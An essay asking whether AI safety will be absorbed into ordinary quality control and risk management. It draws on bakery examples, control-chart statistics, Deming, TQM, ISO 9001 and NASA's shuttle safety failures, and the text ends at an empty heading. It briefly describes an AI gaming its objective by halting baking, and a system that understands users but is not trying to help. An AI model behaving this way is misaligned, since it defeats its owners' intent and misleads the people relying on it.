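# Will AI Safety Stay a Separate Discipline or Become Ordinary Risk Management?

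## The question and its terms

AI safety is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It has its own researchers, funders and conferences, and the companies that train the most capable models employ teams for it. Older industries prevent harm largely through quality control, risk management and safety engineering, which are routine parts of running a factory, a bank or an airline. People who work on AI disagree about whether AI safety will become routine in the same way. Some expect it to merge into the ordinary management of every company that builds or uses AI. Others think advanced AI breaks the assumptions behind quality control, so specialists will still have work that nobody else can do.

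The simplest form of the case for merging is a comparison with bridges. In June 2019 the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, who then led a team at the AI company DeepMind that tested whether machine-learning systems behave as their builders expect. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, introduced the episode by pointing out that no bridge project leaves the job of keeping the bridge up to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". They said that keeping the bridge standing is the point of the whole design, and that the same should hold for AI. Robert Wiblin, the host, had heard the comparison from someone he could no longer name, and Kohli agreed with it when Wiblin put it to him. Kohli himself compared safety work to a seat belt. A driver going one kilometre will probably arrive safely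 without one, but the drivers who make it around the planet will be those who wore one. He said safety work is what lets a company go far with AI, and he rejected the common description of it as a tax.

Even in 2019, DeepMind did not fully treat safety as part of ordinary engineering, the way a bridge project does. Kohli described a sister team that worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could in principle take on any problem, though he thought the two teams' underlying problems were much the same. DeepMind still had safety specialists when Wiblin later interviewed Rohin Shah, who led its AGI safety work. Shah's account gives the bridge comparison some support, since he explained that building a model involves so many interacting constraints that a change made for safety can upset several other things. That is a reason to include safety in the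 design from the start. But the specialists remain few. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Her rough count leaves out the ordinary engineers who make a model reliable, whom Kohli would have wanted to include.

### The terms, in a bakery

Most of the vocabulary comes from outside AI, and a chain of bakeries is enough to tell the terms apart.

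Quality control means measuring a product or process against a specification and correcting departures from it. A baker weighs every fiftieth loaf against the 800 grams on the label and adjusts the machine if the loaves are light. Risk management means identifying, measuring, reducing and monitoring what could go wrong across a whole organisation. The owner of a bakery chain lists risks such as fire, a flour shortage and hazelnut contamination, estimates how likely and how harmful each is, and decides how much to spend on each. A loaf contaminated with hazelnut can weigh 800 grams, pass the baker's check and still put an allergic customer in hospital. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, writes that competent risk management has to consider tail events, which are outcomes with low probability and very high impact.

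Safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards in a system and designing them out or containing them. A bakery mixer, for example, can have a switch that cuts the motor when someone lifts the guard, so that safety doesn't depend on workers following a rule to keep their hands clear. Hendrycks places AI safety inside this discipline, alongside work on aircraft and nuclear power stations. The research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also borrows from safety engineering in proposing that researchers should specify the behaviour they want, design a system to meet the specification, and verify that it does.

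Many large organisations divide their risk work into three lines. In a bakery, the bakers are the first line, because they run the ovens and so carry the risk. The second is a food-safety manager who does not bake, but sets the hygiene rules and checks that the bakers keep them. The third is an internal auditor, who checks that the manager's checks happen. The arrangement depends on the checkers being independent, which means that their pay, reporting line and power to stop a release do not depend on the people they check. A manager whose bonus rises with the number of loaves sold has little independence, even if the organisation chart shows her as separate from the bakers.

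Alignment is specific to AI. It means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a bakery owner puts an AI system in charge of the ovens and tells it to reduce unsold bread, and it stops baking at ten in the morning. Unsold bread falls to almost nothing, as the owner asked, but he didn't intend the system to do it this way. Some writers use a more demanding definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes alignment to mean that AI systems act in accordance with human values, and argues that nobody can identify a stable enough set of values for the goal to be well defined.

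AI safety covers more than alignment. A system could be perfectly aligned with its owner's intentions and still give a customer wrong advice about allergens because its ingredient list is out of date. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to treating "value alignment" and "safety" as the same thing. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), she sees alignment methods as refining the description of what a system should do, and does not count them as safety measures. The scope of "AI safety" is also disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would assign unintended harm to safety and malicious attacks to security, while broader usage includes misuse under safety as well.

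### Two meanings of "obsolete"

The claim that AI safety is a kind of quality control, and that this view of it may become obsolete, can be read as two different predictions. The first is that safety becomes part of all AI work, which leaves a separate field with nothing to do. The second is that AI outgrows the methods of quality control, so the comparison with bread and bridges fails. A company could eventually close its specialist safety team and lose little if the first prediction is right, but if the second is right, it would be without the team when it needed it most.

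Some respected researchers favour merging AI safety into mainstream AI research or engineering, at least in part. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, published a comment by Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. He called aligning AI with human values an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is of fusion research. According to Wiblin and Harris, he later suggested that if Kohli's view is right, it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research". Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI could become safe by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes him calling the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes smart people have made. Achiam counts himself among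 those who worry about AI as a threat to human survival, so someone can favour established engineering methods and still consider the danger exceptional.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the most literal reading of AI safety as quality control. It likens today's safety tests to inspections at the end of a production line, which catch faulty goods but don't prevent the faults. The post predicts that spending on such inspection will become obsolete, a claim to treat with caution because the proposed replacement is a technique the author's own team is developing.

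None of these is a forecast that company risk managers will put AI safety specialists out of work. That prediction has no obvious proponent, so it is better to treat it as an argument and ask what would have to be true for it to succeed.

Companies would need a commercial reason to fix the failures that matter most. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that they would have one when Wiblin asked him about Kohli's interview. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed that making AI do what people want and making it more capable are tightly linked, and he thought a good solution more likely than not. But he distinguished failures that stop a product from selling from those that could push civilisation off course. A system that misunderstands its user is a poor product, so its maker will work on the problem.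 Christiano worried more about a system that understands quite well what the user wants but is not trying to help. Such a system might sell well for some time. He put the chance of losing most of the value of the future at tens of percent, so he and Kohli disagreed about a minority of outcomes, though very bad ones.

Institutions would also need to adapt in time. Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, grants "some truth" to the idea that safety will take care of itself because customers who use AI for important work will pay for reliability. But he objects that this could take too long. Commercial aviation had strong incentives to be safe, yet it took about fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly two orders of magnitude, and Barak does not think AI has that long. On his view, the merging argument could be right about the eventual outcome and still be a poor guide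 to the next decade.

Merging would also require the ordinary methods to work for AI, and "obsolete" in its other sense means that they do not. The closest named proponent of this view is Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts, although he writes about product safety and never uses the term "quality control". Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a familiar loop in which a company builds a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back. He allows that rules of this kind may help, especially early on. He thinks they fail for advanced AI because tests do not reliably show how a system will behave after release, and because a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm in the laboratory, before it is released.

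Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a milder position. According to Tom Reed's notes on an interview, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and he wants to slow AI development while research catches up.

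Both predictions could come true, for different systems. An insurer's ordinary risk managers may well end up overseeing its claims-sorting model, while their methods become inadequate for the most capable models.

### Losing the name, the team or the method

Absorption means the loss of a field's separateness, which can be a loss of its name, its organisation (its own teams) or its method (its own knowledge). A field often loses one of these without losing the others. The British and American governments, for example, each set up an AI safety institute and later removed "safety" from its name, but kept the dedicated staff and their tests of AI models. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Artificially incautious* mentions the renaming in passing, while reporting that OpenAI had turned to both bodies in its work on keeping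 models from giving dangerous help.

AI safety can adopt methods from other fields while keeping its own name and teams. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk management frameworks, although few organisations use them consistently and experts dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI. The people who write these documents still work in AI safety teams, but some of their knowledge now comes from nuclear engineering.

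Whether AI safety has a method of its own depends on which field it is compared with. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) names two differences from mainstream AI research. Safety researchers have to show what nobody can make a system do, rather than what it can do, and they have to put a limit on the worst case rather than improve average performance. But the paper takes its analogy from safety-critical engineering, where the engineers who certify reactors also work on worst cases. The same differences that separate AI safety from mainstream AI research therefore bring it closer to safety engineering, and it could stay distinct from the first while merging into the second.

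The second neighbouring field may not be ready to absorb AI safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues for applying existing systems-safety methods to AI, but finds that few if any risk management approaches in computing can identify problems that arise between a system and its surroundings. Großmann starts from a much more pessimistic position and reaches a compatible conclusion. He thinks the worst harms may come from interactions among many humans and machines, so AI safety is a continuing task that nobody can finish by verifying a property of one model. That sounds much like risk management, though no single company could do it alone.

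Safety work can spread to every company without the specialists disappearing. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* points to cybersecurity, where skilled people work throughout the economy, not just in the firms that build the underlying tools. A security engineer at a hospital has the same training and professional literature as one at a software company. Bridge building also keeps its specialists, which makes it a weaker example for the merging view than it first appears. Everyone on the project wants the bridge to stand, but a large project still hires experts in wind and soil and often has a second firm check the design.

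### Four questions for every case

Factories, NASA, aviation and Microsoft have all had to decide where safety or quality work belongs. Banks, ordinary companies, AI developers and the AI research field are deciding it for AI now. Job titles are a poor guide to what they decided, since a "safety officer" may be a senior engineer who can ground a fleet or a clerk who files forms. Four questions get closer:

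1. Who did the safety work? It may have been the people who made the product, or others whose main job was to check them.
2. To whom did those people report? A checker whose manager also answers for the delivery date has a reason to keep quiet.
3. Could they stop a release? Depending on the case, a release is a shipment, a launch, a flight or the publication of an AI model. Advice that a manager may overrule is a much weaker power than a veto.
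4. What became of their expertise? It may have survived as a profession, passed into everyone's training and tools, or left with the people who held it.

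## Quality control in factories

Medieval craftsmen largely checked their own work. According to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, guilds protected quality by requiring apprentices to train for years and prove their ability before becoming masters. With mass production, workers made the goods and separate inspectors at the end of the line sorted the good from the bad.

Western Electric, which made the equipment for AT&T's national telephone network, set up an Inspection Engineering Department. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, this department later became the Quality Assurance Department of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. The specialists who judged the factory's output therefore worked in a laboratory outside it.

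Quality control began as a discipline with an attempt to improve inspection reports. On 16 May 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell, sent his supervisor, George Edwards, a short memo proposing a better form of report. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the text. The report was supposed to "give at a glance the greatest amount of accurate information", and Shewhart proposed a chart for deciding whether a change in the percentage of defective equipment was significant or just chance.

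Two of his colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, applied statistics to the inspection of finished batches. Their method sets how many items an inspector should check from a batch and how many defective items are enough to reject the whole batch. With such a rule, an inspector can justify stopping a shipment without having to persuade the production manager.

### How a control chart works

Suppose a factory checks 1,000 outputs a day and has found over several months that 2% of them are defective. That is 20 a day on average, but even if nothing in the factory changes, there might be 16 one day and 25 the next. The standard error measures how far the daily percentage typically strays from the average by chance alone. For a defect rate p and a sample of n outputs it is:

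√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

Shewhart set his limits three standard errors above and below the average. They are called "three-sigma limits" after the Greek letter for standard deviation. Here they are about 0.7% and 3.3%, so a day with 7 to 33 defective outputs falls within them. The engineers plot each day's percentage on the chart and check whether it is inside the limits.

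If the process has not changed, a point will fall outside the limits only about once in 370 days. When one does, the engineers have good reason to look for what Shewhart called an "assignable cause", such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of metal. When a point falls inside the limits, they leave the machine alone. Factories used to adjust their machines whenever bad units appeared, and the constant adjustments made the output more variable. A manager who resets the machine after a day with 27 defects is probably reacting to chance, since 27 is only 1.6 standard errors above the average.

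A point below the lower limit is more likely to come from a badly calibrated gauge or a poorly trained inspector than from a lasting improvement.

The choice of three standard errors came from experience at Western Electric. Narrower limits cause more false alarms, and operators who have searched several times for a fault that wasn't there start to ignore the chart. Western Electric later added rules for suspicious patterns inside the limits, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. These rules help engineers notice smaller changes, but they raise the false alarm rate to about one in 90 samples.

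Large changes in the defect rate are easier to catch than small ones. If the factory's true defect rate rises from 2% to 3%, each day's point has only about a one in four chance of crossing the upper limit, so the engineers may wait several days for a warning. If the rate rises to 4%, the chance is about 85%. With 100 checks a day instead of 1,000, the upper limit would move out to 6.2%, and a rise to 4% would trigger a warning on only roughly one day in ten. A fault that affects one output in a million would turn up in 1,000 daily checks about once every three years, so the chart is little help with the tail events that risk managers worry about.

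The calculation also rests on three assumptions:

- **A written specification.** An inspector has to be able to class each output as good or defective, and a second inspector should class it the same way.
- **A stable process.** Each output must have the same chance of being defective, whatever happened to the one before it. A blunt cutter that ruins fifty parts in a row breaks this assumption, because defects then arrive in clusters and the true swings are larger than the formula allows for.
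- **Representative samples.** The outputs that inspectors check must resemble the ones they don't. Checks made only in the morning are no guide to the night shift.

Even when all three hold, the chart cannot show whether 2% is good enough. A stable process will keep producing 20 bad units a day until somebody changes the machines, the materials or the design. Operators usually have no authority to make those changes, but their managers do.

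### Deming's case against inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, took this argument to Japan, where he lectured to senior managers in 1950. He later condensed his teaching into fourteen points, which he published in a 1986 book. The third, as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and then recommends building quality into the product from the start.

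Improving the production process helps both the factory and its customers, whereas better inspection helps customers at the factory's expense. Suppose a factory makes 20 defective units a day and its inspectors catch nine in ten. They scrap or repair 18, and two reach customers. The factory could hire a second team to check everything again, but if it looks for the same faults in the same way, it will tend to miss what the first team missed. Even if it catches more, the factory has still paid for the labour and materials in all 20 units. If the engineers instead find that a worn die causes half the defects and replace it, the factory makes ten defective units a day, the inspectors miss one, and the bill for scrap halves.

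Deming still wanted factories to measure. Iowa State University's *Deming's 14 Points* describes his third point as a move from mass inspection to statistical control of the process, which is what Shewhart's chart is for. Inspection has become much cheaper since Deming wrote. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing*, sensors and AI can now assess every product on a factory floor. That removes the sampling problem, but a camera can reject a part only after the factory has made it. Deming would presumably have been more interested in sending the camera's data back to the people who run the process.

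*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* draws on Deming to compare AI safety tests with end-of-line inspection. It also counts output filters and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as inspection, and accepts that all of this inspection is necessary. The essay argues that inspectors will fall further behind in AI than they did in other industries because companies release new models to hundreds of millions of people within months, users write prompts that no tester imagined, and even a model's builders can interpret little of what goes on inside it.

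The last of these reasons also counts against the essay's remedy of stabilising a model's internal workings during training and use. Deming could tell managers to fix the process because an engineer could find the cause of a defect, such as a worn die. If developers cannot tell what produces a bad output, they will struggle to prevent it as well as to catch it. The essay offers no test results to show that its technique overcomes this problem.

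Remy Wehrung raised a different objection in a comment on *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* on 30 April 2026. Wehrung agreed with the general direction but wrote that applying Deming to AI "requires careful qualification", because AI systems are defined by software and are probabilistic. Being probabilistic doesn't make AI much different from manufacturing, since Shewhart designed his chart for processes that vary by chance. Wehrung's stronger point is that mature high-stakes industries combine safe design with monitoring in operation and oversight after release, and don't drop one layer when another improves. Wehrung added that nobody can assume quality from a system's architecture alone. This view is closer to Deming's teaching than the essay's goal of models that are incapable of failing, because a factory that improves its process still needs to measure whether the improvement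 worked.

The essay also oversimplifies the history by saying that the Japanese listened to Deming and the Americans didn't. During the Second World War, the US War Department recommended Shewhart's methods to American manufacturers, later required them, and ran courses to teach them. American industry had therefore been introduced to statistical methods well before the Japanese competition of the 1970s. The teachers who became famous in the following decades thought the problem was management.

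### Everybody's job

Joseph Juran, who also lectured in Japan in the 1950s, thought quality control had to be an integral part of management. According to the overview *TQM*, he complained that when companies delegated quality to subordinates, top managers no longer thought they needed to take part, and in the end nobody in the company felt responsible.

Armand Feigenbaum gave the wider approach its name. ASQ's *Laying the foundations of modern quality control* dates his book to 1951. It first came out as *Quality Control: Principles, Practice, and Administration* and was later retitled *Total Quality Control*. Union College's *Feigenbaum, Armand and Donald* credits him with the view that quality must be everybody's job, not just the quality control department's. He was also the first to put figures on the costs of achieving quality and of failing to achieve it.

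Quality Magazine's *Quality Responsibility* argues that people quote "everybody's job" out of context, and that Feigenbaum meant it as a warning. When everybody is responsible for quality, nobody may end up taking responsibility for it, so senior managers have to manage it actively. Read this way, the phrase doesn't support closing the quality department. The article illustrates the problem with a photograph of three baseball players looking down at a ball on the grass that they had all gone to catch.

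By the late 1980s many Western companies were adopting these ideas as total quality management, or TQM. Under TQM every department, including sales and finance, was responsible for improving its own work, and executives for setting goals and paying for training. Much of the checking moved to the production line. *Beyond Good Laboratory Practice* describes workers as the "primary inspectors" under such a system. They track the quality of what reaches them from the previous stage, check their own results, and use statistics to find and correct the causes of errors.

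The best-known test of whether this paid off is Easton and Jarrell's *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance* (1998). They compared each of 108 firms that began to introduce TQM between 1981 and 1991 with a benchmark meant to estimate how the firm would have performed without it. The adopters did better on both accounting measures and stock returns, and the gains were consistently larger in firms with more advanced TQM systems. Easton and Jarrell also tested whether staff cuts explained the gains and found no support for this.

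Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?* notes that a later version of the study counted a firm as practising TQM only if its management system substantially addressed the criteria for the Baldrige award, an American national prize for quality. The result therefore applies only to firms that put TQM substantially into practice, not to those that adopted it superficially. The firms were also not assigned to TQM at random. Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt it and carry it through, and more profitable anyway, and a benchmark can remove only part of that difference. Other researchers have found no significant link between TQM and performance, and a few have found a negative one.

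### The ISO 9001 certificate

TQM had no agreed definition, so customers found it hard to know whether a supplier practised it. ISO 9001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 1987, gave them evidence they could ask to see. It sets out requirements for a quality management system, which is the documented procedures, roles and reviews that an organisation uses to keep its products to specification. The EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, have since applied the idea to AI.

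A separate certification body audits the company and decides whether it meets the standard. ISO itself does not issue the certificates (ISO, 2017). The auditors have no production targets, so in one respect they are more independent than a factory's own inspectors. But the company chooses and pays them, and it can switch to another certification body.

Certification bodies audit a company's quality management system rather than its products. A bakery's ISO 9001 certificate means that an auditor found procedures for weighing loaves, keeping records and dealing with complaints, but the auditor may not have tested the bread.

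*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that obtained ISO 9001 certification with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, the certified ones also had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and employees' average annual earnings.

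The effect on safety was much weaker. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is unsurprising, since the standard is mainly about giving customers what they ordered, and it suggests that good quality management alone may not make factories much safer.

Financial evidence is consistent with Levine and Toffel's growth figures. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the US* (2005) compared American firms with control groups before and after the firms' first certification in the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001. Three years after certification, the firms were performing significantly better than every control group, although the size and timing of the gain depended on the group. As with TQM, the firms chose to seek certification, and their managers may have been making other improvements at the same time.

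An average gain can also hide firms that got the certificate and changed little. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor used a survey of ISO 9000-certified firms in China for a 2006 article on "symbolic versus substantive implementation". All the firms had passed an audit, but the article found that they used the required practices more in daily work when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. If customers wanted only the certificate, a firm had less reason to do more than satisfy the auditor.

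*Customization or Conformity?* (1997), by James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell, studied the adoption of total quality management (TQM) in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt TQM to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters were more likely to copy the standard version, which earned them legitimacy because respectable hospitals were by then expected to have TQM. This suggests that AI safety may not be secure even once every company practises it as a matter of course, because the last companies to adopt a practice may get the least from it.

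### What became of the profession

Quality specialists remained a distinct profession after quality became everybody's job. In February 1946, a group of 253 people met in Milwaukee to found the American Society for Quality Control, largely to keep the wartime techniques in use. They elected George Edwards, who had received Shewhart's memo, as their first president. The society now has more than 40,000 members. It has dropped "Control" from its name, reflecting the profession's move from catching defects to managing whole organisations.

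Certification created more work for specialists, though it has grown more slowly than the statistics suggest. *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*, from the CQI, the British professional body for quality, gives 878,664 valid ISO 9001 certificates in 2018 and 916,842 in 2020. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118, covering 2,321,640 sites, up from 837,978 the year before. ISO warned in its 2016 survey that the totals rise and fall with the number of certification bodies that send in their figures, so the number of certified companies did not really rise by three-quarters in a year. One can safely conclude only that roughly a million organisations hold the certificate. Each needs an outside auditor and usually someone inside to maintain the system.

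Some seventy years after Juran objected to executives handing quality to their subordinates, the people who write ISO 9001 evidently still see a need to address it. Brunato, in *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*, calls the latest edition "an evolution, not a revolution", but DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* lists more emphasis on leaders' responsibility among its changes, including a duty to promote a culture of quality. LRQA, in *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed*, expects companies to have until about September 2029 to comply.

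Routine checking passed from quality departments to production workers, who report to production managers. The specialists kept the work that needs more training or more independence from production, such as designing the measurements, auditing and investigating persistent faults. Their method spread much further than their departments did. Hospitals use control charts to monitor surgical errors, and software teams use them to track errors found in routine testing. Statisticians also kept developing the method, adding charts that detect smaller shifts than Shewhart's or track several measurements at once. A production worker can learn to read a control chart in an afternoon, but someone still has to know when the chart's assumptions fail.

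The power to stop a release survived most clearly where a defect could kill somebody. The rules for laboratory studies of products such as medicines require a quality assurance unit separate from the staff who run the study. *Beyond Good Laboratory Practice* calls it unfortunate that the Japanese approach became known too late to influence those rules. American regulations for making medicines go further than the laboratory rules and require every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to reject a batch, however well the production staff check their own work.

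## Safety staff at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety, reliability and quality assurance as distinct disciplines that NASA typically treated as one until 1986. Safety staff looked for hazards and judged which risks were acceptable. Reliability staff worked out how serious the failure of each part would be, and quality assurance staff checked that hardware and procedures met requirements. Because NASA combined these functions for most of its first three decades, its history is a fairly direct test of treating safety as quality control.

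NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had listened to many hours of testimony before they realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

### Who checked the shuttle

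The Rogers Commission thought the combined function had worked well during the Moon landings, when it had a large staff and overlapping checks. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, following only four test flights, its staff shrank at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the booster rockets. Managers apparently assumed that routine flights would need less safety work, even though the number of flights was rising.

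NASA headquarters had the equivalent of about a third of one full-time post for safety, reliability and quality assurance on the shuttle. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for this work across NASA, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent 25% of the time on it for the shuttle and another spent 10%. A week after the accident, a NASA inspector named Huddleston told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the agency was down to about 90 quality control inspectors and planned further cuts. He was the last remaining of five senior inspectors who had audited the main contractors. The newspaper said there was no evidence that the cuts had caused the explosion.

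Most of the remaining safety staff reported to the people whose work they checked. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, most safety units reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. The Johnson Space Center in Houston, which managed the shuttle programme, had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

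Marshall's quality staff checked that hardware met its design specification, which is ordinary quality control. They also acted as a watchdog over the engineers' decisions about using that hardware. This second duty requires telling senior engineers that they are wrong, which is hard for staff who report to the most senior of them.

### The O-ring seals

Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint kept the hot gas in. Since 1982, NASA had classed this joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and that nobody should count on a backup. But most of the paperwork from Marshall and from Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, labelled it "1R", where the R stood for redundant. A manager who read that label would think the second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Marshall's tracking system still had the wrong label five weeks after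 the accident.

Until 1983, NASA's centres had to tell the programme managers in Houston about all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware. That year NASA narrowed the rule so much that it no longer covered flight safety problems. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, had proposed the change and later said he wanted to streamline the system for routine operations. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to the programme managers. In 1985, severe erosion of an O-ring led to a formal "launch constraint" on the next six flights, but nobody told the managers in Houston. A launch constraint signals a problem serious enough to justify not launching.

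No one at Marshall plotted the trend either. The first nine flights had one case of O-ring trouble in these joints. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had erosion or leaking gas. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Rogers Commission that the trend would have been obvious if his staff had put the figures together.

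Bunn was speaking with hindsight. Before Challenger's last launch, one of the first nine flights had been bad, and at least eight of the next fifteen. If the risk had never changed, luck would still produce a split that uneven up to about one time in twenty. An engineer who followed Shewhart's much stricter standard would not yet have looked for an assignable cause. But one in twenty is reason enough to look when lives are at stake, and there was a likely cause. Around the time the trouble became frequent, NASA had doubled the pressure of a leak test on the joints, and the test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings. Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight programme, had heard about the erosion in 1985, but his subordinates told him that the higher test pressure was the remedy.

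On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because the forecast was unusually cold and they feared that cold O-rings would not seal. Thirty-four people joined a conference call about it. Marshall's booster manager attacked the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts, a senior vice president told them, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and they approved the launch. Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the call, and they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

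The people who tried to stop the launch were therefore the engineers who worked on the boosters. This fits the bridge comparison, since they knew the product best. Their knowledge did not stop the launch, because managers with a schedule to keep had the final say. The Rogers Commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, though it would have needed the power to overrule those managers.

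### A new office with the old funding

The Commission recommended an office with direct authority over safety, reliability and quality assurance throughout the agency, independent of the programmes and with enough staff. NASA created one in 1986 and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to lead it, reporting to the head of the agency. The new office kept safety and quality assurance together and added maintainability. The Commission had objected to the safety staff's dependence on the people who built and flew the shuttle, but evidently not to combining safety with quality.

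NASA made many other changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, lists a review of every problem on the list of critical parts, new systems for recording anomalies and analysing trends, and a rule change that let working engineers take part in every stage of the pre-launch review. But Rodney's office did not get direct authority over the safety staff at the centres, who reported to the centre directors.

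NASA's safety staff also still depended on the programmes for money. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the centres' safety organisations got over 90% of their budgets, about $124 million, from the offices whose projects they oversaw and the headquarters offices above those. Johnson's safety director had complained in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Officials at Johnson told GAO that the space station project had significantly underfunded its safety work and refused a request for more money.

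NASA defended the arrangement with a version of the argument for merging. It said that project managers were responsible for every aspect of their projects, including safety, and might leave safety decisions to a central office if that office paid for safety. Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center agreed and said they had no funding problems. GAO accepted that project managers should be responsible for safety and control most of the money for it, but thought the money for checking on them should come from elsewhere.

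GAO found no case in which the funding had made safety work less effective. The Columbia Board later quoted GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but in GAO's text that sentence summarises what the Rogers Commission had said about NASA before the reforms.

### Columbia

NASA did not centralise the funding, and in the 1990s money ran short. John Logsdon, a member of the Columbia Board, said in remarks broadcast by PBS that the shuttle programme's budget and workforce had each fallen by 40%. In 1996, NASA began handing the shuttle's operations to a single contractor, which took over much of the safety work. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half, partly to align them with the ISO 9000 family of standards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that industry commonly used those standards in environments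 very different from the shuttle's.

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry sixteen days later. This time safety representatives sat in all three groups that discussed the damage during the flight, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "simply listened and concurred".

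The Board thought the safety staff were in no position to do more. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so the staff's jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check. They also had no means of running a detailed analysis themselves. One official at Johnson held four safety roles that spanned the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. His review of launch safety for headquarters required him to assess his own work.

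Engineers again raised most of the concerns. They asked for images of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a Boeing computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than anything the model could handle. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. Neither the engineers nor the managers consulted the old team, and no safety officer intervened.

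The Board found that system safety engineering, which studies how the parts of a vehicle might endanger one another, had become "hidden in the other safety disciplines" at headquarters and cut off from mainstream engineering. Since 2001 the programme had required Boeing to analyse hazards only within each subsystem, not across the whole shuttle. Foam from the tank hitting the wing is a hazard between subsystems. When a discipline is merged into others, a department can stop analysing such hazards and still check parts against their requirements for years, with much the same paperwork.

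### An independent technical authority

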